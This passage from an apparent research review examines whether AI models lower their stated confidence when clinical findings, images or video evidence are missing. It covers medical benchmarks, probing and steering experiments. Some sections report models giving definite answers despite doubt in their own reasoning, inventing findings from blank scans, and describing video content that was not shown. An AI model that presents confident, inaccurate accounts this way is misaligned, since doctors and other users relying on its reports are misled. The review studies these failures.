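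The accuracies are unadjusted, so the figures compared with them must be unadjusted too. The table gives averages for the 108 trials with a right answer, calculated from Nazzal's results for each combination.

| Information | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 84% |
| Missing | 94% | 73% |
| Conflicting | 86% | 78% |

Missing information lowered accuracy by 6 points and confidence by 11, so confidence fell by more than enough to match the drop in accuracy. The comparison is rough, though, because two wrong answers account for that whole drop.

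The model looks underconfident in all three rows, but this may not be a fault. The right answer in this test is whichever diagnosis the feature weights favour. Some real patients with the same features would have the other condition, so a confidence of 84% on a clear case may be more realistic than 100%.

In the 27 evenly balanced trials, the model's confidence was too high. An ideal reasoner would give each diagnosis a probability of about 50%, but the model's average confidence was 70% with clear information, 71% with conflicting information and 64% with missing information. In all 27 trials, however, its yes/no judgement was that more information was needed. This judgement worked better than the model's stated confidence, as did the option "too unclear" in the fog experiment.

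The feature list included "missing-information cues", so some case descriptions may have stated that information was missing. Nazzal does not separate the effect of such a statement from the effect of the missing finding itself, so it is unclear what the model reacted to.

Nazzal also ran the test on four other OpenAI models. AUROC2 was highest for gpt-5, at 0.919, and lowest for gpt-5-nano, at 0.644. The newest, gpt-5.5, made no errors, so its AUROC2 is undefined. Its confidence averaged 79% and still varied with the evidence.

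### Missing and conflicting information

In the regression, conflicting information lowered confidence by only 0.1 points, which is not statistically significant. Nazzal concludes that the model responded appropriately to absent information but not to competing information.

The regression alone doesn't support this conclusion, because an ideal reasoner could produce the same result. As in the example of the two urns, a lot of mixed evidence can justify the same probability as a little. Conflict should then lower confidence only by weakening the overall evidence, which the regression already accounts for. By this standard, the extra 4.8-point fall for missing information is harder to justify than the lack of one for conflict.

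The accuracies are better evidence that the model handles conflicting information badly. Conflicting information lowered accuracy by 14 points but confidence by only 6. The five errors behind this drop all occurred in moderate Alzheimer's cases that also contained signs of depression. The model got 4 of these 9 trials right, and its confidence averaged 73%. When the information was clear, it got all 9 moderate Alzheimer's trials right, with 85% confidence. Accuracy in these cases therefore fell by 56 points and confidence by 12. The conflict caused no errors in depression cases, where the model's apparent preference for depression would have helped.

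These results come from three fictional cases, each tested with three prompts, so they can't establish how often the fault occurs. They agree with Kim and colleagues' experiment on contradictory passages, where stated confidence also stayed high when the evidence misled the model.

### Warnings about incomplete information

Tahermazandarani and colleagues used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance examinations. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama-3-8B from Meta and Mistral-7B from Mistral AI. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer. They also computed confidence from token probabilities for every model except GPT-5, whose programming interface doesn't provide them.

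In the first experiment, the researchers added one of three warnings to the questions. The mildest warning was that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. The clinical content and answer options stayed the same.

One of their measures is the *unsafe confident error rate* (UCER), the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly with a confidence at or above a threshold $\tau$:

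$$\mathrm{UCER}_\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat y_i\ne y_i\ \text{and}\ c_i\ge\tau\bigr].$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer and $c_i$ is the stated confidence. The threshold was 0.8. The table compares questions without a warning to questions with the strongest warning.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | UCER |
|---|---|---|---|
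| GPT-5 | 0.828 → 0.836 | 0.809 → 0.798 | 0.034 → 0.028 |
| GPT-4o | 0.784 → 0.804 | 0.909 → 0.895 | 0.180 → 0.130 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.750 → 0.750 | 0.908 → 0.895 | 0.222 → 0.212 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.706 → 0.682 | 0.901 → 0.860 | 0.248 → 0.162 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.498 → 0.496 | 0.987 → 0.971 | 0.498 → 0.492 |

UCER is useful because it counts the answers most likely to mislead a doctor. However, it depends on accuracy as well as confidence, since a model that makes few errors can't have a high UCER. Dividing UCER by the error rate separates the two by giving the share of wrong answers that were highly confident. Without a warning, that share was about 20% for GPT-5, 83% for GPT-4o and 99% for Mistral-7B. UCER is also sensitive to small changes in confidence near the threshold. With the strongest warning, GPT-4o-mini's average confidence fell by only 4 points, but its UCER fell by about a third.

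No warning changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.4 points, although the abstract says that accuracy degrades as uncertainty increases. Such small changes are unsurprising, because the questions contained as much information as before. An ideal reasoner's confidence should also have stayed about the same. Four of the five models were overconfident to begin with, and the warnings did little to correct this. The results don't show what happens to confidence when clinical information is removed.

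### Removing the right answer

In the second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that as the right choice.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence | Token-probability confidence | UCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.428 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 0.871 | 0.913 | 0.424 |
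| Mistral-7B | 24% | 0.998 | 0.657 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 0.691 | not available | 0.186 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16% | 0.970 | 0.280 | 0.828 |

Deleting the correct option doesn't remove any information about the patient either. If a question describes a sailor with scurvy and asks which vitamin is lacking, the description still contains everything needed to answer after vitamin C is deleted from the options. "Insufficient information" is therefore false, although "none of the above" would be correct. A model that knows the answer has no true option to choose, so a low abstention rate doesn't prove that it failed to detect a gap in the evidence. This problem may partly explain why GPT-5 had the second-lowest abstention rate despite being the most accurate model on the original questions.

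The experiment does reveal a fault in confidence. A model that detects that the answer is missing should give very low confidence to any other diagnosis it selects. GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 0.81 on the original questions to 0.69, GPT-4o's fell by 5 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 3. Llama-3-8B's rose by 6 points and Mistral-7B's by 1. These averages include confidence in the "insufficient information" option, so they don't show the models' exact confidence in the wrong diagnoses. But GPT-4o gave a wrong diagnosis with high confidence on 43% of the questions (its UCER).

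Llama-3-8B's stated confidence was 0.970, but its token-probability confidence was 0.280, close to the 0.25 of an even split between the four options. Tahermazandarani and colleagues report token probabilities only for questions without the right option, so we can't tell whether removing that option lowered them.

The figures for Llama-3-8B are also inconsistent. Its UCER of 0.828 is higher than the 0.798 reported for all its wrong diagnoses, confident or not. Its abstentions and wrong diagnoses add up to only 95% of the questions, so the UCER may include replies that the experimenters could not classify.

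The results of the two preprints can therefore both be correct. Nazzal found that one small model's confidence fell when findings were missing. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that models remain confident after a warning and often choose a wrong diagnosis when the right one isn't offered.

### Real and simulated records with sections withheld

A stronger test would delete findings from a case, leave the question and the possible diagnoses unchanged, and measure both confidence and accuracy. *MedClarify* (2026) reports the change in accuracy, but not in confidence, for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on cases from three collections. Hiding the laboratory findings lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, hiding imaging results lowered it by 16.6, and hiding either the symptoms or the physical examination lowered it by about 7 points.

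Li and colleagues also withheld medical findings in the preprint where they withheld paragraphs from chains of facts. They used 200 real emergency admissions for appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis or pancreatitis, from the MIMIC hospital database, and 209 simulated cases based on US medical licensing questions. The model always received the patient's history, along with different combinations of the physical examination, imaging and other tests. It answered ten times for each combination, and its success rate was the share of right answers.

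The experimenters measured confidence before the model answered. It either stated the probability that it could answer correctly, or chose between answering and asking for more information, in which case the probability of choosing to answer was its confidence. To find out whether confidence follows the evidence, they took pairs of combinations from the same case and correlated the change in confidence with the change in success:

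$$\rho_\Delta=\mathrm{Corr}(c_t-c_s,\;\hat p_t-\hat p_s).$$

Here $c$ is confidence, $\hat p$ is the success rate, and combination $t$ contains more evidence than $s$. A correlation ignores the average change, so raising confidence equally whenever another section is added does not improve a model's score.

Token-probability confidence and stated confidence both respond to missing findings, but weakly. On the hospital admissions, the correlation for token-probability confidence was between 0.25 and 0.35 for Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models. For stated confidence, it was 0.25 for Kimi K2.6, 0.22 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.10 for Qwen3.5-4B. The correlations were higher on the simulated cases, at 0.37 to 0.45 for token probabilities and 0.29 to 0.37 for stated confidence.

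One simulated case is a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Qwen3.5-9B named the disease every time when it had the biopsy that confirms it, but in only 4 of 10 attempts when it had just the history and an X-ray. Its token-probability confidence fell only from 1.00 to 0.99 without the biopsy. Li and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it isn't typical of the whole test.

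On the hospital admissions, withholding a section changed Kimi K2.6's success rate by at most 0.1 for about three quarters of the pairs, so its confidence should usually have stayed nearly the same. With the same prompt, token-probability confidence was too high for Qwen3.5-9B on both sets of cases, but too low for Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6.

Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 ways of estimating confidence as models received 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of a case. No family of methods worked reliably throughout. Some kinds of stated confidence did better than token probabilities and sampling agreement on two collections of consultations, but markedly worse on cases from licensing exams. Ren and colleagues propose a method that looks up the typical symptoms of the suspected disease, marks each as supported by, missing from or contradicted by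 the record, and combines the marks into a score. Unlike a single stated number, this method treats missing and conflicting findings separately. In one of their tests, with Llama 3.1, its correlation with accuracy was 0.41 higher than the average of the other methods.

A model's stated confidence may be too coarse to change when a detail is missing. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 out of 10 on 84% of its answers, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124 for any model. Adding history didn't always improve accuracy. In one case, including the patient's age and clinical history led a model to report a broken rib that the radiology report did not confirm.

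A model can also recognise a gap and still answer with confidence. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message and judged whether the reply acknowledged the gap. In one example, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised that the message was incomplete, then gave a definitive answer based on an assumption about the missing half. The test did not ask for numerical confidence.

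### Mammograms replaced or removed

Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, removed the image instead of parts of the text. They replaced mammograms with blank images or unrelated photographs, or left them out, and kept the answer options the same. One task was to choose a BI-RADS category, the standard code radiologists use to report findings and decide on follow-up. The options included "None of the above", which counted as correct when there was no mammogram. Four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters gave every option a confidence from 0 to 100.

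On EMBED, a collection of full breast examinations, Google's medical model MedGemma-4B had an average confidence of 57 in its chosen category when it received the mammograms. Its confidence rose to 95 when the images were blank or missing. It almost never chose "None of the above", so it behaved like the commercial models that invented diagnoses from missing scans. Even if we score its answers against the patients' real categories, a confidence of 95 is far too high, because always naming the most common category would be right only 62% of the time.

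InternVL3-8B's confidence also rose without the mammograms, from 18.5 to 57.6, but for a different reason. It chose "None of the above" on 0.1% of the real examinations and on 76% of those without a valid image, so much of its higher confidence was in the correct choice. Nam and colleagues count both models as examples of confidence that doesn't track the evidence, but only MedGemma-4B is a clear one.

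The models were no more consistent in abstaining. The table shows how often they chose "None of the above" for the BI-RADS question on RSNA, a second collection.

| Model | With the mammogram | Without a valid mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 21% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14% | 91% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63% | 92% |

Like SmolVLM2 in the fog experiment, Qwen2-VL-7B mostly declined to answer even when the image was intact. InternVL3-8B distinguished the two conditions much better, but it could not read the mammograms reliably. On both collections, always choosing the most common BI-RADS category would have been more accurate than any of the four models. On RSNA, reordering the options and adding fillers such as "Not Assessable" changed at least 40% of each model's answers.

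## Whether the loss of evidence registers inside the model

MedGemma-4B stated more confidence when the mammograms were missing, but we can't tell from its output where the failure occurred. It's possible that nothing inside the model registered the missing image, that its internal state changed but its answer did not, or that it computed something like uncertainty and then wrote a reply that didn't express it. The remedy depends on which happened. A model that doesn't register the loss needs better vision, but if it registers the loss and doesn't report it, a different prompt may be enough.

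A vision-language model contains a *vision encoder*, which turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which processes those numbers together with the question. Researchers can train probes, like those Ben-Levi and colleagues used for mirages, on the activations of either part.

### Blurring the part that matters

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, a preprint, blurs only the part of a picture that the question is about. For the question "Is there a spoon in the image?", software looks for a spoon, traces its outline and blurs the area inside. If it finds no suitable area, it blurs the whole picture. The *Visual Sensitivity Index* (VSI) measures how far the model's answer then moves. If $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ as the next token with the clear picture and $p'_k$ its probability with the blurred one,

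$$\mathrm{VSI}=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{p'_k}.$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. It is zero if the blur changes nothing, and it grows as the distributions become more different. Zhang calls a sample (a question with its picture) insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. On a yes/no question, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.93 gives a VSI of 0.04, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.50 gives 0.64. The answer can change even when the VSI is low, because the index depends on the whole distribution. For example, if "yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the answer changes to "no", but the VSI is only 0.045.

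Zhang tested six open models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Idefics3-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The questions came from POPE (whether an object is present), MMVP (basic visual details) and HallusionBench (illusions, charts and diagrams). Between 40% and 97% of the samples were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark.

On 200 samples from POPE and MMVP, Zhang compared blurring the region that the software had picked out as relevant with blurring the whole picture. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% of the samples were insensitive to the regional blur, but only 6% were insensitive to the full blur. The percentages above therefore don't mean that the models ignore pictures.

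### Detecting a blur

Zhang tested whether the vision encoders registered the blur, using the 83 samples in this pool that were insensitive for Qwen3-VL-8B. For each of the six models, a probe learned to distinguish blurred pictures from clear ones using the output of that model's encoder.

| Model | Probe accuracy (chance is 0.50) | Top answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.76 | 6% |
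| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.74 | 8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.72 | 6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.79 | 11% |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 8% |

Zhang subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe accuracy and gets a gap of at least 0.65 for every model. This overstates the contrast, because a probe that had learned nothing would still score 0.50, leaving a gap of about 0.4 to 0.5. Qwen3-VL-8B's low rate of changed answers also follows almost directly from how the samples were chosen, since they were ones on which its probabilities hardly moved. The other five models are better evidence because the samples weren't chosen based on their behavior.

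Zhang concludes that the information reaches the encoder but gets lost on the way to the answer. However, the probes show only that the encoder's output differs between clear and blurred pictures. Blurred photographs compress into smaller files, so anyone could detect many of them by file size without learning whether they contain a spoon. To show that a model loses the answer along the way, a probe would have to recover the answer itself.

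An answer may also stay the same because the remaining evidence still supports it. A spoon-shaped smudge beside a bowl of soup is still probably a spoon. On the fifth of POPE samples where Qwen3-VL-8B was least sensitive, it was wrong only 10.5% of the time. Zhang also reports that its errors became rarer as sensitivity rose, which would make this fifth's error rate the highest. But the model's overall error rate on POPE was 12%, so the 10.5% probably comes from a smaller sample.

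POPE also asks about objects that aren't in the picture. The software failed to find a region for fewer than 3% of POPE's questions, so it must often have blurred something else when the object was absent. A model that keeps answering "no" in those cases is right.

Zhang argues that the blur was strong enough, because the probes could detect it. But a blur can be easy to detect and still leave the object recognisable. The probes also scored higher, 0.86 to 0.91, on samples where the answers changed, so the blur may have changed those pictures more.

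Different models tended to be insensitive to the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models. Zhang suggests this is because their vision encoders were trained similarly. The same correlation would arise if some questions could be answered without the blurred region.

### Looking for the answer itself

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the necessary test. It uses pictures in which a count differs from the familiar one, such as an animal with an extra leg. Probes predict the count, from 1 to 9, from the language model's activations at each layer. When the Qwen models gave the familiar number instead of the true one, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 0.5 in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Later layers increasingly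 favoured the familiar count.

In roughly half of these errors, information about the true count had passed through the encoder into the language model. The paper counts a case if any sufficiently accurate layer meets the threshold, which is an easier test than using one layer chosen in advance. The pictures were also intact, so the result concerns evidence that a model has but doesn't follow.

Experimenters can test whether a model uses such information by changing it. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) replaced a model's internal representation of one picture with that of another partway through the computation. Replacements in early and middle layers shifted the answer scores towards the new picture's answer more often than control replacements did. The shift was less consistent at the last layer tested.

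Even a strong response to missing evidence doesn't show that a model can recognise when too little is left to answer the question. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) removed parts of pictures shown to InstructBLIP, an older open model. Removing the relevant part changed the model's confidence much more than removing a random part of the same size, a control that Zhang's main comparison lacks. But the size of the change barely helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

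### When the index predicts errors

If insensitivity is a fault, insensitive answers should be wrong more often. Zhang tests this with an error-detection AUROC, which is above 0.5 if wrong answers tend to have a lower VSI. The best results came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions, where it scored 0.85 on mathematics and 0.87 on science. These are the two highest of 36 combinations of model and subject, and they rest on only 34 and 46 questions. For MMStar, Zhang blurred the whole picture because the software couldn't reliably find regions in diagrams, so these values come from a different measure than the 40% to 97%.

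In other cases the relation reversed, and answers that depended more on the picture were more likely to be wrong. LLaVA-1.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.29 on mathematics and 0.33 on logical reasoning. Zhang suggests that a weak model's errors in these subjects come from bad reasoning rather than from ignoring the picture. On MMVP, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 15% of the samples where its answers depended least on the picture and 25% of those where they depended most.

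VSI alone was the best predictor of errors in only one of 18 combinations of model and collection on the other three tests. Token-probability confidence was best in ten, and a mixture that included VSI was best in seven. Some of these comparisons are missing many replies because Zhang excluded the repetitive nonsense that Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced on 67% of the POPE questions.

The index was also almost unrelated to stated confidence. On POPE, the correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value for all six models. A reader therefore can't tell from the stated confidence whether an answer depended on the part of the picture the question was about.

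### Videos with the outcome missing

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* is about information that doesn't affect an answer. *TRAPSBench*, a preprint from Meta, argues that models also represent the lack of evidence but fail to express it. It uses 1,404 matched pairs made with a physics simulator, each with one answerable and one unanswerable case. In 202 pairs, a wall hides the outcome in the unanswerable video. In 500, the unanswerable video stops before an unpredictable outcome, such as where a ball lands or which face of a die ends up on top. In the other 702, the unanswerable case has a complete video but asks a question that the video couldn't answer, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

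The authors tested 16 models and had three language models judge the replies. The *Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score* (PECS) combines accuracy with selective abstention:

$$\mathrm{PECS}=\mathrm{Acc}\times\max(0,\ \mathrm{AbsRec}-\mathrm{FalseAbs}).$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy on the answerable cases, $\mathrm{AbsRec}$ is the share of unanswerable cases on which the model abstains, and $\mathrm{FalseAbs}$ is the share of answerable cases on which it abstains. A model that always abstains or never abstains scores zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 63.4% and abstained on 49.4% of the unanswerable cases and 1.5% of the answerable ones, which gives 0.634 × (0.494 − 0.015), or 0.30. Its published score is 0.292 because that figure is the average of the PECS scores for four groups of pairs. The published score was the highest of any model when the prompt didn't mention abstaining.

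A second prompt added an instruction to answer "I don't know" if there was too little evidence. The table shows how some of the models changed.

| Model | Abstains, unanswerable | Abstains, answerable | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.199 → 0.564 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% → 57% | 0.6% → 1.4% | 0.064 → 0.400 |
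| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 0.142 → 0.155 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 35% → 46% | 9.6% → 12.7% | 0.079 → 0.101 |

The instruction multiplied abstention on unanswerable cases by a median of 1.9 among the Gemini and Qwen models that take video directly, and by a median of 2.6 when the GPT-5 models, which receive separate frames, are included. Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently distinguish most of the unanswerable cases, since it rarely abstained on the answerable ones. The paper concludes that the instruction lets the models use an ability they already had. But the instruction may also make a model check the evidence when it otherwise wouldn't, in which case the model had no judgement to suppress under the ordinary prompt.

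The reasoning that some models write before they answer gives more direct evidence of suppressed doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 classified about 100 replies per model in which the model had answered an unanswerable case. In 17% to 24% of these replies, the reasoning expressed doubt but the final answer was definite. In at least three quarters of the failures, then, the written reasoning contained no doubt that the answer could have left out. Between 87% and 99% of the replies described something the video did not show.

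Poor perception can't be ruled out, although the authors call the problem one of expression. On an earlier version of the test set, the models correctly named the colour of a die's top face in only 25.5% of the answerable videos and abstained on 1.8%. Guessing among the six colours would give about 17%. A model that can't identify the top face when it is in view is unlikely to notice that the video stopped too soon.

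### Reading the difference between the pairs

To look for an internal signal, the authors trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable cases. Within a single group of pairs, a probe did this perfectly from the model's first layer. The authors give this result little weight, because a video with a wall in it looks different from one without. When they shuffled the labels, probes in the other two models scored about 0.5, so the perfect scores did not come from leaked labels.

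Their main test therefore trains a probe on one group and applies it to another. A probe that had learned to recognise walls would fail on complete videos with impossible questions. The table gives the average AUROC for each kind of transfer. The second number in each cell covers only the unanswerable cases where the model failed to abstain, and their answerable partners.

| What differs between training and test | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
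|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the video or the question is at fault | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Hidden or unpredictable outcome | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Both | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.72 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the highest value was 0.91, for a probe trained on videos with a wall and tested on impossible questions about unpredictable scenes, and the lowest was 0.57. The second numbers matter more because they show that the probes weren't merely predicting which replies would contain an abstention.

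However, the scores are probably too high, because the authors chose the best layer for each pair of groups by looking at the test results. Qwen3-VL-8B has 37 sets of activations to choose from. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests similar probes on text, calls a score selected this way an optimistic upper bound. Selecting the layer this way matters particularly here because the two classes are so easy to separate. If all the unanswerable cases in a group differ from the answerable ones in some consistent way, even an arbitrary direction may separate them well at one of the layers. Fixing the layer in advance would remove this bias.

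### Steering the model towards abstention

Probes can't show whether a model uses what they read. The authors therefore changed the activations directly. For one group of pairs, they averaged the activations over the unanswerable cases, subtracted the average over the answerable ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $\mathbf{v}$. While the model answered questions from a different group, they added a multiple of it to every activation at layer 20:

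$$\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

They used a positive $\alpha$ on answerable cases to make the model abstain, and a negative $\alpha$ on unanswerable cases to make it answer. The table gives abstention rates for Qwen3-VL-8B without steering and at the strongest steering setting. Each row covers 50 pairs, all run with the prompt that allows "I don't know".

| Source of the direction | Applied to | Answerable cases | Unanswerable cases |
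|---|---|---|---|
| Videos with a wall | Unpredictable videos | 18% → 90% | 76% → 0% |
| Impossible questions about the wall scenes | Unpredictable videos | 18% → 100% | 76% → 4% |
| Impossible questions about the wall scenes | Videos with a wall | 0% → 48% | 46% → 14% |
| Unpredictable videos | Videos with a wall | 0% → 2% | 46% → 40% |

The last two rows compare two directions on the same videos, with a push of the same size, and only one had much effect. The model therefore doesn't abstain just because steering disturbs its activations. The direction that had little effect here still raised abstention to 70% on answerable videos from its own group. Steering also raised abstention on answerable cases in the other two models, from 25% to 57% in Gemma 4 E4B and from 16% to 50% in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B.

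With the ordinary prompt, steering raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on answerable cases only from 0% to 1%, averaged over eight combinations. The authors conclude that the prompt acts as a gate between the internal signal and the output. But the direction may only make the phrase "I don't know" more likely once the prompt has suggested it, and have little effect otherwise. The same pattern was weaker in Gemma 4 E4B and absent from LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, so such a gate isn't a general feature of these models.

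The three models that could be probed and steered also gained least from the instruction to abstain. The large commercial models showed the clearest hidden ability in their replies, but their internal states aren't public. The case for "encoded but not expressed" therefore combines behaviour from one set of models with internal evidence from another.

### Does a readable signal amount to knowing?

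*TRAPSBench* and Ferdous both credit models with knowledge that they fail to express. A more modest reading is that the activations only contain information that a researcher with labelled examples can use to build a detector. A photograph's file size contains information about blur in the same sense, but this doesn't mean the file knows the photograph is blurred.

Some of what a probe detects may come from the wording of the question rather than the model's own processing. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examined SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable text questions on which probes reach 0.97 to 0.99. A classifier given only each question's words, without their order, scored 0.87, so most of the signal was available in the wording. A probe trained on SelfAware still scored 0.76 on a set built to avoid the same cues, so wording didn't explain everything. The size of the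 problem varies by task. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), word counts and text length predicted the correctness of a model's trivia answers with an AUROC of only 0.585, close to chance.

A probe can also detect something real that has little to do with whether the answer is right. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted errors into chains of arithmetic. Probes detected the corrupted text almost perfectly, but their output did not indicate whether the final answer was right. Zhang's blur probes had the same weakness. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) found that probes could partly recover which items in a picture belonged to the correct solution, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on its larger problems. Predicting whether the model's answer would be right was harder, at 0.52 to 0.61. The paper does not conclude that the model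 had already solved the task internally.

Internal signals can predict a model's errors, but not always better than signals from its output. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports probe AUROCs above 0.95 for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL on hard POPE questions, where output confidence scored 0.53 to 0.55. But across three models and four tests, the probe did better in only 7 of 12 comparisons. In the text-only experiments of *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the spread of the first token's probabilities separated a model's hesitant errors from its confident ones better than a probe did.

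Steering is stronger evidence of knowledge than probing because it shows that the signal can affect behaviour. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) had already found directions in text-only models that influence abstention. But this influence doesn't establish what a direction represents. *TRAPSBench* acknowledges that its direction might capture a general style of hedging, and that strong steering may push activations outside their normal range. The paper shows that the direction is enough to cause abstention but leaves open whether ordinary abstention depends on it.

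Whether this counts as knowledge depends partly on the definition. If knowledge only has to be information that can affect behaviour under the right conditions, Qwen3-VL-8B probably has it for the videos with a wall. If the model must also act on that information without help, it mostly fails, because it answered 72% of the unanswerable cases. The second definition is the relevant one for people relying on the model's replies. The first matters to engineers because connecting an existing signal to the output may be easier than creating one.

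### How a model computes its stated confidence

None of these experiments shows how a model arrives at a number such as 95%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, an ICML paper from Google DeepMind. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B on text question answering, without visible reasoning. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break and a request for its confidence. The model could compute its confidence when it reached the request, or compute it right after the answer and retrieve it later.

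Language models process text from left to right, so at the line break the model has no access to the request that follows. Kumaran and colleagues nevertheless found that steering the activations at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the confidence rating also changed the rating, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

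They then swapped the line-break activations between questions. When a question the model had answered with high confidence received the activations from a low-confidence one, the model's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swapping between two high-confidence questions did not have this effect. The line break therefore seems to carry the level of confidence, not just the content of the answer.

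In another test, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the flow of information between positions. With a short prompt, stopping the final position from reading the line break changed the first token of the confidence rating in about 21% of cases. Stopping it from reading the question and answer instead changed that token in about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. This supports the idea that the model retrieves a stored value, but most ratings stayed the same even when the final position couldn't read the line break. The researchers therefore describe retrieval as the dominant route, not the only one.

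The stored value is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the value as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was worse at detecting errors than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

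The study also supports the deflationary reading of probes, because probes could recover both confidence and correctness from positions where steering did nothing, including the token after the line break. Information can therefore be readable where changing it has no effect on the reply.

Stated confidence may stay high in fog because it mostly reflects how well the answer fits the question. "Dog" is a suitable reply to "What is the object inside the red box?" whether or not the box shows a dog. This explanation would also be consistent with Kim and Kang's finding that stated confidence dropped sharply only when the answer belonged to a different question. It is a conjecture, because Kumaran and colleagues used questions with no image or passage to remove. Repeating the swaps between clear and foggy versions of one photograph would test it.

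Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that push stated confidence up in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and measured how strongly it preferred high confidence numbers to low ones, both with its own answer in the prompt and with the right answer in its place. On some questions, the preference was much stronger with the wrong answer. They traced this difference to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that recurred across three sets of questions.

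Altering these components greatly changed the stated confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, replacing the activity of ten components with an average lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. That doesn't establish that the new confidence follows the model's knowledge, because a constant confidence can produce nearly the same scores. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. The intervention may therefore have lowered confidence on every question without making it more responsive to the information the model has.

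## Training models to lower their confidence when evidence is missing

Vision-language models learn mostly from questions paired with the right image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, an October 2026 preprint, argues that this training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image when the question alone reveals the answer, and never penalises it for answering when the image is missing.

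The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. With the image, the lowest average loss any model can reach is $H(A\mid Q,V)$, the uncertainty about the answer $A$ that remains once the question $Q$ and the image $V$ are known. A model that ignores the image can at best reach $H(A\mid Q)$. The difference is the information that the image adds to the question:

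$$I(A;V\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V).$$

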